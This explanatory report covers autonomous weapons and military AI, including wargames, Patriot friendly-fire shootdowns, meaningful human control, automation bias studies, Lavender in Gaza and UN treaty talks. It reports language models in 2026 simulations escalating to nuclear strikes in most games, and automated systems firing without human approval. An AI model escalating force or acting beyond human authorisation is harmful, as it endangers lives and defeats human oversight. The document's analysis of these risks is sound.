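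The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI command system. During joint exercises, Japan and the United States set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy, while China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When that failed, China began a submarine campaign, sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine. China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

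Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths in the game "really raised the temperature", and that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The riskiest arrangement was to have machines make decisions while people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. Japan and the United States kept people in charge and sent machines forward, which was safer but left the initiative to China. Players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve, so a government might loosen human control at the worst point in a crisis.

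RAND calls the study exploratory, and it rests on one game. The machines did not exist, so people had to imagine how they would behave. The published sequence of events is also stronger evidence for the danger of misunderstanding than for the danger of speed. The Americans had time to puzzle over the odd blockade, and the allied side, where people made most of the decisions, sank the submarine.

The simulations published in 2026 instead test how language models behave when they play national leaders. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in crises between two nuclear powers, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports that the models played 21 games over 329 turns, and that at least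 one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their AI players avoided war in a border dispute, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a fixed ladder of options.

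If they are right, the result matters for weapons too, because a military gives its software a goal by definition. But the players in these games took turns, and no game tested exchanges that happen in fractions of a second. *AI as Strategist* describes experiments suggesting that AI agents could trade dozens of strategic moves a day while people watch, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. Even that pace would leave time for someone to intervene.

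There is no battlefield evidence on clashes between autonomous forces. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim, published in June 2026, that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 without human oversight. If true, this would be the first publicly reported case of its kind, but the drones were attacking people, not each other.

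### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of automated engagement involve the American Patriot missile system. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, writes in a CNAS (2017) paper that it was among the first American weapons able to use lethal force with little human oversight. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the crew responds to the system's prompts in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system engages without any input from the crew.

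Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a coded challenge to the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

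The Register (2004) reports that Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had classed the jet as a ballistic missile. Scharre's book recounts that officers ordered the launchers made ready, expecting to decide later whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's whole record in the war. The table lists the main causes that the board and the British inquiry identified, along with the remedies they proposed.

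| What went wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a descending jet | Base it on the weapons Iraq actually had |
| The Tornado's transponder was silent, probably after a power failure that the cockpit did not show | A warning for every kind of failure, and a check after take-off |
| The Tornado battery had no direct link to headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit | Better sharing of radar tracks between air defence systems |
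| Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system | More operator control, with new software, displays and training |
| Flight routes took no account of where the batteries were | Safe return corridors for friendly aircraft |

US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. The Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles and let other skills decline.

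Britain began carrying out its inquiry's recommendations in 2004, and the American armed forces later replaced the faulty transponder standard. The Defense Science Board expected a more ambitious fix, in which Patriot would merge by about 2015 into a new, better-connected system called MEADS. But the United States withdrew from that programme, and Patriot remains in service.

### How rare errors add up

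Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot batteries wrongly shot down two of them, or about one in 20,000. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, so two of the 11 targets the batteries engaged, or 18 percent, were friendly, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of the targets engaged are friendly.

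The chance of at least one wrongful engagement also grows with use. If each engagement has a chance p of being wrongful, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 63 percent over a thousand engagements.

| Wrongful engagements | After 100 engagements | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
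| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4.9% |

Ukraine reported shooting down about 5,300 long-range drones in November 2026. A fully automatic defence that fired as often and made one error in every thousand engagements would make about five wrongful attacks a month. Showing that a system's error rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 realistic engagements in a row without an error, far more than the two publicised test shots by American CCAs.

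These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a thousand drones running the same software. If they were independent, a thousand engagements at one error per thousand would produce one error on average, and the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million. If instead every drone met the same unusual situation at once, and the software misread such situations one time in a thousand, the average would still be one error. But the chance of no errors would be higher, at 99.9%, and the chance of ten or more would rise to one in a thousand, because all thousand drones would attack wrongly together.

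In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A report by congressional auditors, quoted in the AI Incident Database, traced the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. A second battery that had run the same software for as long would have had the same error, so it would have given no protection.

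An enemy can also exploit the fact that many drones run the same software. Horowitz and colleagues describe how specially made data can lead image-recognition software to misidentify an object with high confidence. A trick that fools one drone would probably fool every drone with the same software. Repeated testing may miss the problem because, as League and Dawson point out about language models, every copy has the same biases, so a thousand runs only repeat them.

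### The replies

People make terrible mistakes under stress too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In the 2003 war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The machine was also not the only cause of the Tornado's loss, since a crew chose to fire.

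A fair comparison of human and machine error would need error rates for both in the same conditions, which nobody has. It would also have to account for how errors spread. The *Vincennes* crew made one wrong decision, and Iran's government had days to choose its response. Machines that returned fire automatically could turn the same mistake into a battle, even if they made fewer mistakes than people.

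Another reply is that a drone has no instinct to protect itself, so programmers can set it to hold fire until a threat is certain, even at the risk of being hit. This is a strong argument for cheap drones, because losing a $400 FPV drone is less serious than starting a war by mistake. The argument is weaker when the software protects a warship with 300 people on board. Holding fire also gives an advantage to an enemy that does not, and commanders can change the setting in a crisis, as the RAND players did. Agreements on how opposing machines should behave near each other could help, if both sides trusted them.

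Automatic defences have also run for decades, mostly without disaster. Altmann and Sauer accept this but point out that such weapons stay in one place or on one ship, fire at incoming missiles and shells, and follow narrow rules for short periods. Drones that roam over a border for hours and pick from many kinds of target would have far more chances to make mistakes. Two automatic systems have also rarely encountered each other. One such encounter took place in the Gulf in 1991, when the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. An automatic gun on the nearby American frigate *Jarrett* mistook the cloud for a target, fired at it and hit the *Missouri*. Nobody died. The *Missouri* did not shoot back because it had no software that would have done so.

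## What human control requires and where it fails

The gun on the *Jarrett* hit a friendly ship because nobody had to approve its shots. The obvious remedy is to put a person in charge of each attack, as many governments promise in some form. That person can still have little control if, for instance, they know only what a screen shows and have ten seconds to approve the attack.

### The phrase "meaningful human control"

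In March 2013 a British defence minister told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, the defence ministry had written that letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, pointed out the conflict and urged the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the group with coining "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and some governments then took up.

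People set the limits of every mission, even when the weapon picks its own targets, so a promise of "human control" alone does not rule anything out. In 2013, Article 36 therefore asked for three things in each attack. The operator must have information about the target area, the likely effects and why the system suggested this object, a person must start the attack by a deliberate act, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the result. That November, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked diplomats meeting under that UN weapons treaty at what point human control stops being meaningful.

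Critics called the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments defined what the word required. That is fair, but without a definition, governments can all endorse the phrase while disagreeing about whether any given weapon meets it.

The meaning of "attack" also matters, because the duties that international humanitarian law places on an attacker apply to each attack. One attack may destroy several objects, such as a column of tanks. But if a commander could treat a week of drone strikes across a province as a single attack, one legal judgement at the start would cover them all. The advocacy group Article 36 fears that autonomy will broaden the meaning of the word in this way.

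### Five conditions

These demands come down to five conditions, each of which an investigator could check after a strike.

| Condition | What an investigator would ask | A way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator understands the weapon | Which objects will it attack, and which does it confuse? | The operator trained on an older version of the software |
| The operator knows the target and its setting | What did the operator know beyond the label on the screen? | The video shows a truck but not who is in it |
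| The operator has time to judge | How long did the operator have, and how many other requests were waiting? | Thirty requests arrive at once |
| The operator can intervene | Did the link work, and could an order still stop the weapon? | Jamming cuts the link |
| Someone answers for the result | Who decided, and what did they know? | No record shows why the software chose this target |

An attack can meet some conditions for human control and fail others. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the decision itself, but it had about a minute to decide and the aircraft had been misidentified.

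### Limits set in advance

None of the five conditions strictly requires a person to approve every shot. A warship's crew controls its automatic guns by deciding beforehand what they may shoot at and when to switch them on. A commander could control a drone in the same way by limiting the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

Suppose a drone searches for military trucks in a region where ten civilian trucks an hour pass through every 100 square kilometres, and its software mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a military one. If it searches 100 square kilometres for five hours, it will encounter about 50 civilian trucks, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. If it searches ten square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter an average of 0.5 civilian trucks, and the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. Limiting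 the drone to one attack would prevent a second mistaken attack without reducing the chance of the first.

The tighter limits also cut the number of military trucks the drone finds by a factor of 100, so a commander who wants more targets will be tempted to loosen them.

Article 36 argues that, in places of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer search always mean less control, because people move around and the commander's information gets old. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to predict than a single street. Limits set in advance therefore work best against ships, radars and missiles in places with few civilians. They offer much less protection in a town, where whether a person is a lawful target may depend on what they are doing at that moment.

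### One CCA mission, controlled both ways

Imagine a fighter pilot leading two CCAs that guard tanker aircraft over the sea. The software reports an unknown jet 120 km from the tankers, flying towards them at 250 metres per second. If the jet carries missiles with a range of 90 km, it could fire on the tankers in two minutes. A CCA's missile needs perhaps a minute to reach the jet, so the pilot has about a minute to decide.

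| Condition | The pilot approves each shot | A commander sets limits before take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the weapon | Needs to know why the software calls a track hostile | Needs to know that, and how the software handles cases nobody listed |
| Knows the target and setting | Sees this jet's speed, height and transponder reply, but only through the drone's sensors | Knows only which kinds of aircraft the drone may attack, and that airliners should be elsewhere |
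| Has time | About a minute | Hours, but working from a forecast |
| Can intervene | Can refuse, or cancel until launch | Can cancel while the link holds; after that, only the limits apply |
| Answers for the result | The pilot, for this shot | The commander, for the limits |

Suppose the unknown jet is an airliner that has strayed off its route and has a broken transponder. The pilot might notice that it is flying straight and level at an airliner's usual height, or might be too busy to notice. The commander's limits would protect it only if someone had thought to exclude aircraft that fly like airliners.

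An air force can combine preset limits with human approval, as the US Air Force did on a small scale in its July 2026 missile test, when the software fired within such limits after an operator ordered it to. The limits reduce the number of decisions that reach the pilot, and approval covers some of the cases they miss.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Approving each shot becomes harder as the number of aircraft grows. If eight aircraft each send 15 requests an hour, the operator receives 120. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes 3,600 seconds, which is the whole hour. The general rule is:

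share of the operator's time = aircraft × requests per hour × seconds per check ÷ 3,600.

Delays start well before the share of the operator's time reaches 100 percent, because requests arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of 30 × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u)) seconds before the operator looks at a request, where u is that share.

| Aircraft | Requests an hour | Checking time per hour | Average wait before a check starts |
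|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 30 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 6 | 90 | 45 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 105 | 52.5 minutes | 105 seconds |
| 8 | 120 | 60 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 10 | 150 | 75 minutes | Keeps growing, to about 15 minutes after an hour |

With seven aircraft the operator appears to be coping, but the jet in the earlier example would fly 26 km while its request waited. A fighter pilot would also have to fly their own aircraft, and past proposals gave one pilot up to eight drones. These results depend on the assumed rate of 15 requests an hour. Over an empty sea each aircraft might send one request an hour, and checking all eight would take four minutes of that hour. In a battle all eight might send requests at once, and the last would wait three and a half minutes.

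An armed force can reduce this workload in several ways, each with a drawback. The operator can spend 15 seconds on each request instead of 30, so that checking requests from eight aircraft takes half of each hour. The operator can approve targets in batches, which requires a broader meaning of "attack". The software can fire unless the operator objects, which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. It can also send only its most confident suggestions, but then nobody sees the rest. Hiring more operators avoids these problems but loses much of the saving in staff that makes autonomy attractive.

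When the aircraft lose their link, the operator can no longer control them, and they follow a rule set beforehand. If they must hold fire, an enemy can stop them from attacking by jamming the link. If they may finish attacks the operator has already approved, each approval needs an expiry time, because a lorry travelling at 50 km/h moves about eight kilometres in ten minutes. If they may choose new targets within preset limits, a time limit alone does not keep them near the planned area, because a jet flying at 200 metres per second covers 120 km in ten minutes.

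After ten minutes of jamming, the eight aircraft would have stored up 20 requests for the operator. Clearing them once the link returns takes another ten minutes, in which 20 more arrive, so the backlog does not shrink.

### Automation bias in experiments

Even an operator with enough time may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI lie more in this over-reliance than in the technology itself. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

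*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds, then ten real ones in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

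People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. With other factors held constant, about 20 percent of those with the least background in AI switched, compared with 25 percent of those in the middle and 16 percent of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

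Some people switched to the right answer, however, so switching is not the same as bias. The participants also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50, so taking advice was often sensible.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. They estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the source was well tested, a distinction the public hardly made.

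The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the 516 rounds they counted for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 45 percent therefore probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI.

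Work outside the military also suggests that expertise reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work like their own.

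These results are mildly reassuring about trained people who check a few cases carefully, but they are weaker evidence about an analyst on a twelve-hour shift whose commander wants more targets. Accurate automation may also make matters worse. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality, presumably because they stopped expecting mistakes.

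### Lavender in Gaza

The best-documented case of people reviewing an AI's advice about whom to kill is the Israeli army's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza, although much of the evidence is testimony from unnamed officers. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine with its Hebrew partner Local Call, reported that the army had used the program to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. The program scored people, analysts approved names, and pilots dropped the bombs, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and humans were formally in the loop throughout.

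The six intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham said the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and that its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point (summarised in Fortune, 2024). A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reported that a person's score could rise for reasons such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appearing in Hamas files, or often changing address and phone number. Frequent changes of address and phone number are a weak clue in a war that has driven most of the population from their homes.

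The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were not militants by the army's own loose criteria. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people. The Washington Times (2024) quotes one officer who called the human reviewer a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Often the reviewer checked only that the target was a man. That would catch the error if a woman was using a militant's phone, but not if Lavender had given a civilian man a suspicious score.

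The army denied this. Its statement, IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian, says the army uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It calls the program "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says the army's directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The directives could require this even if the officers' accounts of what people did are accurate. The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender estimated how likely each person was to be a militant.

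The Post reports more varied checking times than Abraham does. Vetting a target from Lavender or from Gospel, a related program that suggests buildings and other sites, took from three minutes to five hours. The army used to require two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's reporting when they call the claim that checks took only seconds "likely incorrect". The reporting is evidence against 20 seconds as a general rule, but if some units skipped confirmation, some checks probably did take 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems.

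Lack of staff does not seem to explain the haste. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) reports that the army announced it had hit 15,000 targets by the 35th day of the war, or about 430 a day. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If only 30 of them vetted targets for eight hours a day each, they would have had more than half an hour for each target hit. This estimate leaves out the suggestions they rejected, whose number nobody has published. But an Israeli intelligence source quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* said it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target.

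Orders from above are a more likely explanation. Anadolu, summarising an investigation by +972, reports that the chief of staff told the cabinet after two days that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and that Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. A former legal adviser to the army told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli veterans' group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the limit in this war at about 15 for a low-level militant. The army says its assessments follow the law.

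A Human Rights Watch researcher says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that the technology is a problem, but that how an army uses it is a matter of "human decisions". Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible choices. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue that Lavender itself violates humanitarian law.

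If the officers' accounts are accurate, several of the five conditions were not met even though a person approved every strike. Some soldiers had little training in the system, reviewers had too little time, and reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an analyst or an algorithm.

### Dignity

Some people object to killing by machine in itself, so safer or slower machines would not satisfy them. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* lists the dignity of human life as one reason for human control, alongside compliance with the law and accountability. The dignity argument is that a person about to die is owed a decision by someone who understands what death is, and that software that matches people to a pattern treats them as objects to sort. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert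 on unlawful killings, made a version of this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and that the gunner often never sees them. They also doubt that it matters to the dead whether a person or a machine decided. If a machine would kill fewer people by mistake, they argue, requiring a human decision means that some civilians die for the sake of a principle. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner's commander at least judged whether to attack that place at that time. They can also accept machines that attack radars and missiles and object only to those that select people. But the dignity argument also counts against a person who approves a target's name in 20 seconds, and campaigners usually do not want to take it that far.

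### Responsibility when nobody foresaw the strike

Suppose the CCA in the earlier example, working within preset limits, shoots down the airliner. The programmers warned that the software sometimes makes mistakes, the commander set reasonable limits, and the aircraft cannot be punished, so there may be no one who can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly take the blame for each death.

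One answer is that the commander accepted the risk. An officer who fires artillery near a village knows that some shells fall short, and is responsible for the decision to fire but not for the path of each shell. A state can also compensate victims' families without finding an individual guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

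But criminal courts usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a commander who followed tested procedures would rarely meet that standard. Human mistakes can also go unpunished, as nobody faced punishment for the Tornado shootdown. Autonomy would make it harder to hold someone responsible, because investigators would have to reconstruct a choice that no person made. Tight limits on the situations a weapon can meet make it easier, because its commander could have foreseen a larger share of them.

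The opposite danger is blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator in such systems a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An operator who approves 120 requests an hour is formally responsible for all of them, and the people who set that workload may escape blame.

### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

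Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for more than 15 years that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He argues that a machine feels no fear or anger, does not seek revenge and can risk its own destruction while it waits for certainty. He supports the comparison with an American army survey from the Iraq war, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians. The Israeli army has made a related claim, telling the Post that its software had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

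How many people die depends on the number of strikes as well as the accuracy of each one, and software changes both. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that Gospel produced 100 a day. That is 730 times as many. If an army attacks even a modest share of the new targets, no plausible gain in accuracy would offset the increase. Supporters reply that hitting the enemy faster shortens the war. When the Post published its investigation, the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months and local health officials had counted 45,000 dead. Their count did not separate fighters from civilians, and the army disputes their data.

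Article 36 objects on different grounds, that the law's balancing of civilian harm against military advantage has no correct answer a machine could calculate. It also argues that the rules get their force from people who are free to break them and choose not to. Soldiers can show mercy that no rule demands, for example by declining to shoot an enemy who is washing or asleep, whereas Arkin's machine would lawfully fire.

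If a machine became more accurate than the person checking it, human approval could start to cause deaths, as when the *Vincennes* crew misread data their computer had recorded correctly. Supporters of approval would then have to defend it on grounds of dignity and responsibility alone, and say how many additional deaths they would accept to preserve them. Without comparable error rates for people and machines, neither side can say whether machines are close to that level of accuracy.

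## What states, campaigners and companies want

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon and on some principles for using one. In November they did not agree to negotiate binding rules, and instead gave themselves until 2028 to work out an "instrument" whose legal force is undecided.

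In 2019 the parties to the talks agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained" (CNAS, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, 2021). They disagree about whether existing law already ensures this, and about which weapons a new rule should forbid.

### The two-tier approach

Most proposals for new rules follow a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed banning autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the others.

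A government can endorse the two-tier approach and still ban very little. Few armies want a weapon they cannot command, so the proposed European ban of 2022 would hardly affect anything in use. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go much further, covering the drones that reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight.

The proposals also leave out much of what people find destabilising about drones. They come from international humanitarian law, which protects the victims of war and barely covers how wars start. A rule that a person must approve each attack would slow a clash between two swarms, but it would not limit how many Shaheds a country may build. Most of the proposals would not cover the Reaper or Lavender.

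### Campaigners

Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organisations. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. The treaty would require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

In its August 2026 briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, Stop Killer Robots argues that states should start negotiating a binding instrument now, because autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield and 130 countries support such an instrument. It says one year of negotiations would be enough, since states already have a text to start from after more than ten years of talks. It wants governments to settle their remaining differences while they negotiate, and to go ahead without any that refuse to take part.

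Campaigners have had to keep lowering the minimum they would accept. The draft that went to the experts' last session left out their main demand, a ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026) nevertheless urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo years of progress. Governments adopted a weaker text. Three days later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the result as a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Accepting it makes sense if the talks lead to a stronger treaty, but it also shows opponents that they can remove more without losing the campaign's support for the process.

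### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, wants two rules that governments had left out of the draft. The first, set out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present or nearby, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces to adopt these weapons if armies develop them, and armed groups to acquire and modify them.

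The other rule would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers. Software that classed the bus as a target while it carried soldiers could later hit civilians.

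Under these rules, a Harpy could still attack radars, and a CCA could in principle fire on an enemy fighter jet without a person's approval, subject to the requirements on human control. No autonomous weapon could search for pickup trucks or infantry. This would be a heavy restriction in Ukraine, where soldiers on foot and in light vehicles are the most common targets near the front. A critic could ask why a machine may kill a tank's crew but not a rifleman. The ICRC's reasoning suggests one answer, which is that software can tell a tank from a civilian object much more reliably than it can tell a fighter from someone who is surrendering.

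The ICRC asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. At a meeting in September 2026, its delegate described the experts' old mandate as finished and argued that the only sensible next step was to write the treaty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supports a binding treaty. He has called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant since 2018, and in 2023 he set 2026 as the target for a treaty, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

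### The states that want a treaty

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that it launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, 70 of them CCW parties, in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Its count refers to versions of the draft from before the final cuts.

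States made their own arguments at a preparatory meeting the week after the experts finished, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, which would weaken it. New Zealand said a binding instrument would be durable and set common standards. Mexico argued that the remaining disagreements were a reason to negotiate, because they showed which points needed a rule. Panama saw little use in repeating the old discussions and suggested cutting them to five days a year if negotiations did not begin.

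These states and their opponents mainly disagree about whether governments should agree on the substance before or during negotiations. Norway, which also wants a treaty, said the open questions "can and should be resolved" in the negotiations. The United States said the experts first needed more time on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Both positions are reasonable in themselves, but after more than a decade of talks, asking for more time is also a convenient way to prevent a treaty.

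### Britain, France and Germany

In September 2025, France, Germany and 40 other states declared the draft ready for negotiation. Britain did not, as the campaign group Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

France sees the CCW as a place for technical work that leads to an instrument. It listed four subjects that the experts had not settled: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, testing, and how accountability would work in practice. It told the September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would accept a different one if that brought consensus. In November it called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" and avoided the word "protocol", according to a Politico report cited in *You cannot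 hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both wordings leave room for the United States to stay in the process.

Britain maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that the work should focus on applying it. Its 2022 defence AI strategy says weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". In September Britain asked for a mandate that would preserve the consensus and draw on legal, military and technical experts. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries that resisted binding rules in November.

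### The United States and Directive 3000.09
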